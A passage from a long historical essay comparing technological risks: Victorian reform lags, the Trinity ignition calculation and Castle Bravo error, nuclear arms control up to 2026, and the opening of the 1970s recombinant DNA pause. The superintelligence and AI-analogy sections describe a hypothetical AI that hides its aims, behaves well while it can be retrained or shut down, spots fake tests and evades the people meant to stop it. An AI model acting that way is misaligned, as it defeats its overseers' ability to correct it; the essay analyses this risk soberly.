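The union row starts with a parliamentary committee that heard evidence against the ban on workers' combinations. Parliament lifted the ban that year, 1824, but restricted unions again in 1825. It did not give them secure legal status until 1871 or the right to picket peacefully until 1875. The schooling row starts with a parliamentary inquiry into the education of the poor, followed by the first government grants to schools. An act of 1870 then provided for schools wherever there were too few, and attendance later became compulsory.

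All of these lags depend on what counts as effective. If the 1848 act was good enough, the lag for public health was six years. It is also hard to credit the 1875 act with the longer lives that followed, because scarlet fever was becoming milder at about the same time, and historians still argue over how much sanitation and better food each contributed.

Parliament could pass laws quickly when it wanted to. In May 1842 a royal commission published drawings of children dragging coal carts through mine tunnels, and by August a law barred all women and girls, and boys under ten, from working underground. So the time it takes to write a law only partly explains the delays elsewhere.

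Part of the explanation is that the people harmed had little power. Manchester had no member of Parliament of its own before 1832, and the Reform Act of that year gave the vote mainly to middle-class men. Many working men in towns got the vote in 1867 and many in the countryside in 1884, but about 40% of men and all women still could not vote. Secure union rights, compulsory schooling and firm sanitation requirements came after 1867. The early factory acts, however, did not depend on workers' votes. Workers marched and petitioned for them, with support from evangelical Christians and from landowners who disliked mill owners.

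### Who paid, and why Britain could recover

The gains from the Industrial Revolution were as large as its defenders say. By the 1890s wages had more than doubled and life expectancy in the large towns had reached 39, and both kept rising, far beyond any earlier level. If Crafts is right about population, workers might well have become poorer without industry. But most of the people who worked in the mills in 1810 died before the large gains arrived, as did many of their children. It makes little sense to count the comfort of a handloom weaver's great-grandchildren as compensation to him.

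Both views can be true, and Britain could also have had industry with earlier laws. The magistrates of 1784 had already thought of a ten-hour rule. The state also knew how to send inspectors into workplaces, because its excise officers regularly inspected breweries and other businesses to collect taxes. Opponents said shorter hours would ruin the industry, and in 1837 the economist Nassau Senior argued that a cotton mill made its whole net profit in the last hour of the day. Parliament cut the hours anyway, and on Allen's figures output per worker across the economy grew faster between 1830 and 1860 than in the thirty years before. The laws may have cost something, but they did not cause the ruin Senior had predicted. Most of the delay looks avoidable, at least for limits on children's hours.

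The case for earlier sewers is less clear, because capital was scarce and the experts were partly wrong. Chadwick thought foul air caused disease. In the late 1840s he helped run a commission that flushed London's sewage into the Thames, from which many Londoners got their drinking water. This probably worsened the cholera epidemic of 1849. London began building a proper sewer system ten years later.

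London could correct that mistake because it was still a rich and functioning city. Industrial harm came to one family or one trade at a time, so Parliament, the medical profession and the statistical offices survived and could deal with it. The same growth that crowded the towns later paid for their sewers. Slow change did not protect the weavers or the children of Liverpool, whose losses could not be undone, but it gave the country time to try again. Parliament passed at least six factory acts between 1802 and 1850 and could follow a failed one with another, whereas the Moriori council of 1835 had a single decision to make and no chance to revise it.

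## Two bomb tests calculated in advance, Trinity in 1945 and Castle Bravo in 1954

Some of the physicists who built the first atomic bomb feared for a time that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, which would have left nobody to try again. They calculated that it could not, and the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 confirmed this. In 1954 physicists from the same laboratory, Los Alamos, calculated how large the explosion would be in a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo, but the real explosion was about two and a half times as large. In both cases, people had to decide whether to go ahead with an untested, high-stakes technology based largely on a calculation.

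### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In the summer of 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would later run Los Alamos, gathered a small group of theorists at Berkeley to discuss the atomic bomb. The traditional account, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), is that they settled the atomic bomb question quickly and spent the rest of the meeting on the hydrogen bomb. An atomic bomb splits heavy nuclei, while a hydrogen bomb uses the heat of an atomic bomb to fuse light nuclei. One of the theorists, Edward Teller, realised that the same heat might fuse nuclei in the surrounding air or sea. If each fusion released enough energy to cause more, the reaction could spread around the world.

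Not everyone in the group took this seriously, but Oppenheimer did, and he went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) recounts Compton's later recollection of thinking that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to run such a risk. The physicist Hans Bethe doubted the idea from the start. In Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he recalled that Teller very quickly came to agree with him, and that Oppenheimer did too after seeing Compton. At Los Alamos, Teller then had Emil Konopinski, another member of the Berkeley group, work through the problem in detail.

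The best-known version of the argument is LA-602, a report that Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in August 1946, a year after the test. It probably follows the wartime reasoning closely. The nuclei most likely to react in air are those of nitrogen. When two of them fuse, the products fly off and collide with other nuclei, which keeps the air hot, but they also pass energy to electrons. Fast electrons give off X-rays, and air is transparent enough for the X-rays to escape. So the reaction can spread only if fusion heats each new region of air faster than radiation cools it. Physics Today gives the ratio that the three physicists used to compare the two:

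safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production

If the factor is above 1, the reaction dies out. When the physicists were unsure of a quantity, they chose the most dangerous value. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would fuse whenever they came close enough to touch, and that every fusion would release as much energy as the most energetic likely reaction. Even with these assumptions, the factor stayed above 1 at every temperature.

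The safety factor fell to between 1.6 and 2.5, depending on the estimate, when the nuclei reached about 10 million electronvolts, or more than 100 billion degrees. The physicists found this disquieting, but no bomb then planned could have heated enough air to that temperature. A small pocket would lose its energy to the cold air around it, so the bomb would have to heat a sphere about 57 metres in radius. They estimated that this would take the complete fission of about 1,500 tonnes of bomb fuel, even if all the energy went into heating the air, and they thought at most 1% of it would. The Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium, so the real margin was far larger than you would infer from the safety factor alone.

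### What the physicists left open, and whom they told

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller showed that a simple front of burning air would go out, but they allowed a "distant possibility" that some more complicated kind of burning could keep itself going. They added that even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. Because their argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis, they called further work highly desirable. Teller had told Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists at Trinity had been extrapolating further from what they knew. He was arguing for the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a reason to play up the earlier uncertainty.

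A more alarming version comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton for a magazine in 1959. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* recounts that Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Bethe later rejected this completely, writing that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." LA-602 supports him in that it compares two rates of energy and never calculates a probability. Later work by Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood at the Livermore weapons laboratory also supports him. They found in 1979 that it would take a 20-million-megaton bomb to ignite even an ocean with twenty times its actual share of deuterium, or heavy hydrogen.

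The danger was therefore never real, but the few people who assessed it had a stake in the answer. Ord points out that wartime secrecy prevented outside review and that the scientists badly wanted the bomb to work. He suggests that the project could at least have asked a second team to analyse the problem independently, and a "red team" to make the strongest case against going ahead. The rest of humanity had no say, and the army did not even warn families living near the Trinity site, whose land received fallout from the test.

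### Castle Bravo and the wrong kind of lithium

The United States exploded its first full-scale hydrogen bomb in 1952. Its fuel was liquid deuterium, which needed so much refrigeration that the device was the size of a building. Castle Bravo, tested at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954, instead used a solid compound of lithium and deuterium, which would allow a bomb small enough for an aircraft to carry.

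Lithium comes mainly in two forms, lithium-6 and lithium-7. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the nucleus splits into helium and tritium, the heaviest form of hydrogen. The tritium then fuses easily with deuterium and releases a great deal of energy. The designers knew this, but they expected lithium-7 to absorb a neutron and become lithium-8, which would take seconds to decay, far too long to matter in an explosion. In fact, very fast neutrons break lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron (Sitaker, 2016, *Lithium fission energy*). About 60% of the lithium in the bomb was lithium-7, so this reaction supplied a lot of extra fuel.

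Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* gives the calculated yield of Castle Bravo as 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, although Ord gives the forecast as 5. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, nearly double the top of the designers' range and about a thousand times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

The explosion destroyed much of the test equipment and spread radioactive coral dust over inhabited islands to the east. On Rongelap the dust fell like snow, and children played in it. The Americans had not moved the islanders away before the test, and took about two days to evacuate them afterwards. Many had burns and lost their hair, and many of those exposed as children later developed thyroid tumours. The dust also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, which was outside the danger zone the United States had announced. All 23 crew members got radiation sickness, and the radio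 operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September.

The weapons programme recovered from the error and even benefited from it. Los Alamos learned how lithium-7 behaves, and the isotope became the standard main fuel in American hydrogen bombs. The people of Rongelap went home in 1957, after officials assured them the island was safe, but left again in 1985 because they no longer believed it.

### How far to trust a calculation

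The same community of physicists made two important calculations about nuclear explosions and got one of them badly wrong. Ord stresses that the mistake came in the later one, when the scientists knew more about fusion and had spent much longer on the problem. He thinks they should have required more than 99% confidence that the ignition calculation contained no major error, and he doubts that they could have justified it.

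With two colleagues, Ord had worked out in 2010 how to take this kind of error into account. The chance that the argument is wrong has to enter the estimate:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

If the argument is sound, ignition is impossible, as Bethe said. But suppose, purely for illustration, that the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and that a flawed argument would leave a one in a thousand chance of ignition. The total risk would then be one in 100,000, more than three times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton. When a calculation puts a risk at almost nothing, most of the remaining risk comes from the chance that the calculation is wrong.

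The Bravo calculation was more vulnerable to error than the Trinity one. Bravo's designers had to predict an amount, so leaving out one reaction made their answer wrong. Konopinski and his colleagues only had to show that one quantity was smaller than another, and they exaggerated the danger at nearly every step, so they could have been wrong about many details and still reached the right conclusion. Two calculations are also far too few to give an error rate.

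But overestimating the known reactions does not protect against a missed one, and the mistake with lithium-7 was a missed reaction. The ignition work seems to have missed one too. In Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth’s atmosphere on fire?*, the physicist Michael Wiescher says that Oppenheimer's group overlooked the bomb's huge release of neutrons, which react with nitrogen in the air and leave long-lived radioactive products. This did not affect whether the air would burn, but it suggests that the physicists who were right about ignition were not much better at listing every relevant reaction than those who miscalculated Castle Bravo.

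### Dangers that nobody intends

Bostrom imagines a history in which scientists forecast Bravo correctly but were wrong to believe that Trinity would not set the air alight. In this scenario, which he calls "Castle Bravissimo", all life on Earth ends in 1945. He uses it to introduce the "type-0 vulnerability", one of several ways a technology could destroy the civilisation that invents it. In this type, the technology carries a hidden risk that makes devastation the default outcome of its discovery, even though nobody wants it. By devastation he means at least the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

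Bostrom's definition also requires the disaster to come from bad luck rather than rivalry, so the people in charge would have gone ahead even if they had all been able to agree on what to do. He admits that his own example may fail this test. If the Los Alamos scientists had found a 1% chance of ignition and had needed ten years to check it, they would have wanted the whole world to wait. But they might have tested the bomb anyway for fear that Hitler would get one first. Bostrom therefore offers a clearer example, in which a particle physics experiment unexpectedly turns the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Physicists who have studied this possibility consider the chance negligible, but their analysis could also contain a hidden flaw.

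The two kinds of danger have different remedies. Better checking can reveal a hidden risk, but when rivals already know about a risk and take it anyway, they need an agreement that lets them all stop. A company that builds a dangerous AI system because it expects a competitor to do so needs such an agreement, however good its safety research is. Work begun to beat a rival can also continue out of habit after the rival is gone. Germany surrendered two months before Trinity, and most of the scientists who had joined the project to beat Hitler carried on.

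### One try at superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book that superintelligence has to work the first time failure would be fatal. Developers can study and correct an AI system while it is too weak to overpower humanity. At some point they will run one that is strong enough, and their safety measures must then work under untested conditions.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task with three kinds of engineering. Space probes are hard to build because engineers cannot repair them after launch, so a leaking valve can end a mission. Nuclear reactors are hard to run because the margin between useful power and disaster is narrow. Operators can control a reactor only because a small share of its neutrons, under 1%, emerge late. If the reaction grows beyond that margin, its power multiplies faster than anyone can respond, as happened at Chernobyl in 1986. Computer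 security is hard because an attacker looks for an odd input the designers never considered. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would combine all three difficulties, since it would be out of reach, faster than its operators and able to look for weaknesses in its own restraints.

The uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima worked on the first attempt, without a full-scale test. Its designers could test the parts separately and had a good theory of how they would behave together. AI developers have no comparable theory. They train a model on vast amounts of data and cannot reliably read its aims from the billions of numbers that result, so nobody can calculate a safety factor for a superintelligence, even one as low as 1.6.

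Many AI researchers reply that developers will not have to rely on theory, because weaker systems provide real tests. Companies release each model to a few users and then to many, and they learn from what goes wrong. AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 did harm, but people survived and could study what had happened. If each model is only a little more capable than the last, most of these lessons should carry over. A system with dangerous aims would also probably have predecessors with similar aims that acted too early and got caught. On this view, the first truly dangerous system would follow a long series of trials, much as the Moon landing followed ten earlier Apollo missions.

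Yudkowsky and Soares answer that gaining power changes the conditions under which a system was tested. If a system has aims its developers would not like, its best course is to behave well while they can still retrain it or switch it off. Once they no longer can, it loses that reason to behave well, so its behaviour could change completely even if its aims stayed the same. One would therefore expect a long record of good behaviour from a safe system, but also from an unsafe one that was able to wait.

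This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on good behaviour alone. The 1952 hydrogen bomb had performed roughly as its designers expected, but it contained no lithium fuel, so nobody could have learned about lithium-7 from its success. Likewise, no safe test can give an AI system a real chance to escape correction. Researchers can fake the chance and watch what the system does, but a capable system may notice that it is fake.

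Still, the argument about having one try shows how serious an error would be, but not that an error is likely. An AI system would have to keep its hidden aims through repeated retraining, conceal them from researchers who can examine its internal workings, and avoid revealing them while it was still weak. Yudkowsky and Soares think a capable enough system would manage this, while their critics expect enough early failures to serve as a warning. Those failures would help only if developers found the cause. If developers only trained the system to stop the behaviour they had noticed, it would do better on later tests but be just as dangerous.

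### Embryos, one at a time

Editing or selecting an embryo happens on a much smaller scale. As with IVF, doctors treat one family at a time and can stop after a failure. A single edited embryo seems unlikely to meet Bostrom's definition of a type-0 vulnerability.

But a hidden danger on the scale of Bravo is possible. A DNA variant that seems harmless, or even helpful, could have an effect that nobody has looked for, just as lithium-7 did, and the effect might not appear until middle age. The number of people at risk would then depend on how quickly embryo editing spread. If clinics edited 100 embryos a year and a disease took 40 years to appear, about 4,000 people would carry the change before anyone knew of the danger. At 100,000 embryos a year, about four million would. If the edits were heritable, some of those people's children would carry the change too.

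So trying a procedure on one person at a time protects a society only if doctors follow the first children for long enough and other parents wait for the results. Even then, it doesn't protect the first children, who, like the people of Rongelap, would bear the consequences of an experiment they had not agreed to.

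## Living with nuclear weapons since 1945

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Governments had no rules for the weapon at first. They took about 25 years to agree on most of the treaties and practices that now govern it, and they built bombs much faster than they made rules. Humanity's survival so far gives some hope that a society can live with a power that could destroy it, but how much hope depends on how much of that survival was due to luck.

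### The Baruch Plan

A few scientists saw the arms race coming. Before the bomb existed, Leo Szilard, who first thought of a nuclear chain reaction, tried to persuade other physicists to keep their work on fission secret. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to approach the Soviet Union about sharing control of the bomb before a race began. They refused, and agreed that Bohr should be investigated for leaking secrets. Soviet spies with no connection to Bohr were already getting secrets out of the project.

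In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan for international control to the United Nations. A new authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining onwards, and send inspectors everywhere. Once the system worked, the United States would give up its own bombs, of which it had about nine. Baruch also wanted swift punishment for violators, which neither the Soviet Union nor any other country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban the bomb and destroy existing ones first, and settle the inspections afterwards. Neither side would go first, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949.

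*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which try to explain this failure. Zaidi and Dafoe blame the growing hostility of the Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. This is easy to believe, because only the Americans would have had bombs, or known how to make them, until the plan's last stage. But Stalin had ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945, so he might have rejected a fairer plan too.

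### The build-up and the Cuban crisis

By 1962 the United States had more than 25,000 warheads and the Soviet Union had about 3,300. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 in 1967, according to Pentagon figures quoted in Tsui's *Number of Nuclear Warheads* (2000). The Soviet stockpile later grew larger than that, and the world total passed 70,000 in the mid-1980s (L'Orient Today, *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons*, 2026). *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) estimates that countries had built about 125,000 warheads in all, about 97% of them American, Soviet or Russian.

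The most dangerous moment came in October 1962, when American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy and his advisers spent almost a week debating in secret, and many of them wanted to bomb the sites. Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead. On 28 October the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to take American missiles out of Turkey. The Americans didn't know that Soviet troops in Cuba already had about a hundred short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion.

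During the Cuban missile crisis, 17 years after the Trinity test, the American and Soviet governments still had no quick way to talk to each other. One of Khrushchev's letters took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy. Khrushchev announced his final decision over Moscow radio because it was faster than sending a telegram. Kennedy was helped by a week of private debate, which leaders in a faster crisis would not have.

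### Rules after the fright

The two governments learned from Cuba fairly quickly. In August 1963 they opened the hotline, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. In the same month they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, which had angered the public since Castle Bravo nine years earlier. But it did little to slow the arms race, as both countries went on to conduct more tests underground than they had conducted in all the years before.

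Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, was meant to prevent this. The five countries that had tested a bomb promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire one, and to let inspectors check, in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. According to Boudreaux, as summarised by Hatz, the treaty succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed because the superpowers could by then destroy each other. Neither was trying to lock in a lead, and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

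Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, South Africa built a few bombs and then dismantled them, and Ukraine and two other former Soviet republics agreed to return the weapons on their territory to Russia. The treaty is probably only part of the reason the number stayed low, because allies of the United States and the Soviet Union also relied on those countries' weapons for protection.

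The superpowers first limited their own arsenals with the SALT I agreement in 1972. That was 27 years after the first bomb, less time than Victorian Parliaments took to deal with sewers and schooling. But SALT I froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads, so both countries put several warheads on each missile and their stockpiles kept growing. Large cuts came only when the Cold War was ending, which suggests that arms control depended on better relations at least as much as it produced them.

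People also developed a habit of not using the bomb. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald calls this habit a taboo, and points to wars in which a nuclear power accepted defeat or stalemate against a country without one, as the United States did in Vietnam. Fear of retaliation explains this restraint less well than it does restraint between superpowers, though nuclear powers may also have feared drawing in the enemy's allies.

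The public may not share the taboo. In 2017 Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published a survey in which they asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran. Most said they would approve of a nuclear strike that killed two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. Approving a strike in a survey is easier than ordering one, but if only officials hold the taboo, it could disappear when they are replaced.

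### Arms control in 2026

The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and President Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, which left the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Russia offered to keep to the limits if the United States did. President Trump wanted a treaty that included China, whose arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads to more than 600, but China refused.

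In May 2026, members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) failed to agree on a final document for the third review conference in a row. The biggest dispute was between Iran and the United States, which had bombed Iranian nuclear sites that were under international inspection. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the conference president called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". The treaty remains in force, and WTOP News' *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that it has 191 parties.

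In late September the Kremlin said that talks with Washington should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no negotiations (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

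Countries held an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026, less than a fifth of the peak. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian. In *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), SIPRI expects the total to start rising again, because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads more slowly while countries deploy new ones faster. The institutions that formed after the Cuban missile crisis still partly exist, but governments have let the limits on the largest arsenals lapse without agreeing on replacements.

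### Three near misses

On 27 October 1962, the tensest day of the Cuban crisis, American destroyers dropped small practice charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. They did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine was very hot, its batteries were low, and its crew could not reach Moscow to find out whether war had started. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, later recalled that the exhausted captain ordered his men to prepare the torpedo, and that Vasili Arkhipov, a staff officer of equal rank, helped to calm him down. Historians disagree about how close the captain came to firing, because the story rests mainly on memories recorded decades later. If Orlov was right, one man's judgement prevented a nuclear attack, and it was luck that he was on B-59 rather than one of the three other submarines in the area that also carried a nuclear torpedo.

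Procedures played a larger part in catching a false alarm in 1979. Early on 9 November, screens at several American command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighter planes and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers then checked the raw data from satellites and radars, which showed no missiles, and ended the alert within minutes. Data from a simulated attack had got into the live warning system. The military responded by building a separate centre for such tests, a good example of adaptive capacity. But seven months later a faulty computer chip, worth less than a dollar, set off new false alarms.

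On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a false alarm because he did not fully trust the new system and reasoned that a real American attack would not begin with only five missiles. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have waited for ground radar to confirm the attack, so the claim that he alone saved the world is an exaggeration. But relations between the two countries were terrible after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month, and a report of incoming missiles would have given frightened leaders very little time to respond.

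People sometimes disagree about whether such cases are good or bad news, since each shows that a safeguard worked but also that earlier ones had failed. Nobody knows how often the last safeguard would fail, which is the important number. If there have been ten comparable scares since 1949 and each had a 10% chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of getting through all ten was about 35%. If each had a 1% chance, it was about 90%. Both possibilities fit what happened, and governments may be hiding other near misses.

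### What 77 years without nuclear war prove

Another approach ignores the near misses and uses only the record of survival. From 1949, when a second country got the bomb, until 2026, there were 77 years without nuclear war. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating the chance of an event from its past frequency, which works even if the event has never happened:

yearly risk = (number of wars + 1) ÷ (number of years + 2) = 1 ÷ 79 ≈ 1.3%

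The rule assumes that, before anyone saw the record, every yearly risk between 0 and 100% was equally likely. This is a strange assumption, since it gives even odds that the risk was above 50% a year. Another common starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, lowers the estimate to about 0.6%, so 1.3% is only a rough figure.

The record also limits how high the risk could plausibly have been. If the yearly risk is *r*, the chance of getting through 77 years is (1 − *r*)⁷⁷. That chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 3.8%, which is the upper limit at the usual 95% level of confidence. The table shows that the record does little to distinguish between risks below that limit.

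| Yearly risk | Chance of 77 years without war | Chance of at least one war in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
| 2% | 21% | 87% |
| 4% | 4% | 98% |

If the risk of nuclear war were 1% a year, a war would be more likely than not over the next century, yet the chance of going 77 years without one, as the world has since 1945, would still have been 46%. At 2% a year, the chance would have been 21%. The record is therefore much too short to prove that nuclear deterrence works, but it does count against the gloomiest forecasts. Anyone who put the risk at 10% a year in 1949 was almost certainly wrong, because the chance of avoiding nuclear war this long would have been about 1 in 3,000.

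All these figures assume that the risk was the same every year and that each year was independent of the others, but neither is true. The risk was surely higher in 1962 than in 1995, and one crisis can make the next more likely or, as happened after the Cuban missile crisis, less likely. If the risk varied, the record is mostly evidence of its average over the period. That average could be a poor guide to the future, when there will be three large nuclear powers instead of two and perhaps no binding limits on any of them.

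### Do survivors underestimate the risk?

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that people tend to underestimate dangers that would have killed everyone, because nobody can look back on such a disaster. They called this gap in the record the anthropic shadow.

Suppose a nuclear war would kill everyone on Earth, and you start out thinking the yearly risk of one is equally likely to be 0.1% or 3%. The chance of 77 years without nuclear war is 93% if the risk is 0.1% and about 10% if it is 3%. By ordinary reasoning, you should now be about 91% confident that the risk is 0.1%. But on the strongest version of the shadow argument, you should still be at 50%, because anyone alive in 2026 would find 77 years without nuclear war whatever the risk was.

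The main objection is that your being alive is itself evidence that the risk was low. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, because he would be dead, but he should still suspect that they missed on purpose. Likewise, humanity was much more likely to last until 2026 if the yearly risk was low. The shadow argument leaves out this evidence because it takes survival as given. Teruji Thomas defends the objection at length in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). The objection seems right, although philosophers still disagree about how people should reason from their own existence.

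In any case, the shadow matters much less for most nuclear wars, because they would leave many people alive to record them. Suppose a war would have killed a third of humanity. At a risk of 1% a year, the chance of no war by 2026 is 46%. If we pick a person at random from everyone alive in 2026 across all the ways history could have gone, the chance that this person remembers no war is only slightly higher, at about 56%. The table above is therefore a reasonable guide for wars of that kind, if its other assumptions hold.

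### Where the comparison with AI holds and breaks

AI researchers and politicians often compare AI with nuclear weapons. Hatz finds that writers justify the comparison by pointing out that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, matter greatly to national power, and could do harm on a global scale. The comparison is most useful for thinking about rivalry. For example, the failure of the Baruch Plan suggests that countries will reject an AI agreement that keeps one of them permanently ahead, regardless of how the technology works.

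The comparison is weaker as a guide to designing controls. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and hard to make. Advanced AI depends on specialised computer chips, which only a few companies can produce, and one researcher in the review, Baker, thinks inspectors could use them to verify a treaty. But chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive. Once a developer has trained a model, anyone who gets hold of its weights, the numbers that make it up, can copy them, which is impossible with plutonium. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) stresses how cheaply models spread after that.

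Nuclear facilities are also fairly easy to see. American and Soviet satellites could count missile silos and bombers, so each side could check much of what the other said. Satellites can find a large data centre too, but a photograph doesn't show which program its computers are running or what that program can do.

Governments have controlled nuclear weapons from the start, and only nine have them now, so a few leaders could make the important agreements. Private companies lead AI development, though, and some release their models for anyone to download. No AI disaster has frightened everyone the way Hiroshima did, either. For these reasons, many of the works that Hatz reviews express doubt that an AI agency could simply copy the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and has often struggled to enforce its rules.

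Some strategists want to adapt deterrence instead. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which countries avoid racing to superintelligence because each expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Nuclear deterrence works because some weapons, especially those on submarines, would survive a surprise attack and could strike back. The AI version would require a country to notice a rival's project in time and be able to stop it, which is much harder if the project is mostly software and progress is fast.

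The biggest difference between nuclear weapons and AI is that a nuclear weapon has no agency. A warhead cannot make plans, try to escape its silo or deceive inspectors. Arkhipov and Petrov had to deal only with other people and faulty information, because the weapons could not act on their own. An AI agent can take many steps without asking anyone, and if its aims conflicted with its operators', it might try to get around the person whose job was to stop it. Deterrence might not help either, because it relies on leaders who fear for their lives and their countries, and an AI system might have no such fear.

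Armed forces may also use AI in nuclear command, control and communications, and SIPRI describes this use as an area of growing uncertainty. Software could help officers spot false alarms, and might have recognised that reflected sunlight had triggered the Soviet satellite warning. But Petrov distrusted his equipment partly because he knew it was new and partly because an attack with only five missiles made no sense. An officer who has watched an AI system give the right answer for years would find it much harder to overrule, especially with only a few minutes to decide.

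## The pause on recombinant DNA research, 1974 to 1976

In July 1974, eleven American biologists asked scientists everywhere to stop doing certain experiments with DNA, including some they had hoped to do themselves. Nobody had fallen ill, and the easiest method of joining DNA was barely a year old. Researchers held off for about seven months, agreed on safety rules at a meeting in California, and went back to work. Unlike the physicists at Los Alamos, they had no enemy to beat. People who think scientists can restrain themselves usually cite this pause, but it worked under conditions that are hard to reproduce.

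### A tumour virus in a gut bacterium

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, wanted to carry new genes into animal cells. He later explained in *Nature* that he chose SV40, a monkey virus, because it can insert its DNA into the chromosomes of the cells it infects. His team planned to attach some bacterial genes to the virus's DNA. They also considered putting the combined DNA into the bacterium *E. coli*, which would copy the DNA every time it divided. But SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut.

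In June 1971 Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, was so alarmed that he telephoned Berg. Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". If the *E. coli* bacteria escaped, they might spread cancer genes from one person's gut to another's. Berg asked other scientists what they thought, and that autumn he put off the step involving the bacteria.

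Early polio vaccines had accidentally exposed several million people to SV40. Researchers who met in January 1973 found no sign that the exposure had changed cancer rates, though they wanted a fuller study. This finding was reassuring about the virus, but a gut bacterium carrying its genes would have been a new kind of exposure.

Meanwhile, joining DNA became much easier. An enzyme called EcoRI cuts DNA wherever a particular short sequence occurs and leaves "sticky" ends, so two pieces cut this way will join even if they come from different species. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen used it to combine two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to each other. Each plasmid made bacteria resistant to a different antibiotic, and *E. coli* copied the combined ring. When Boyer described this at a conference in June 1973, someone called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." The participants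 asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the dangers, and the academy put Berg in charge.

### The letter and the meeting

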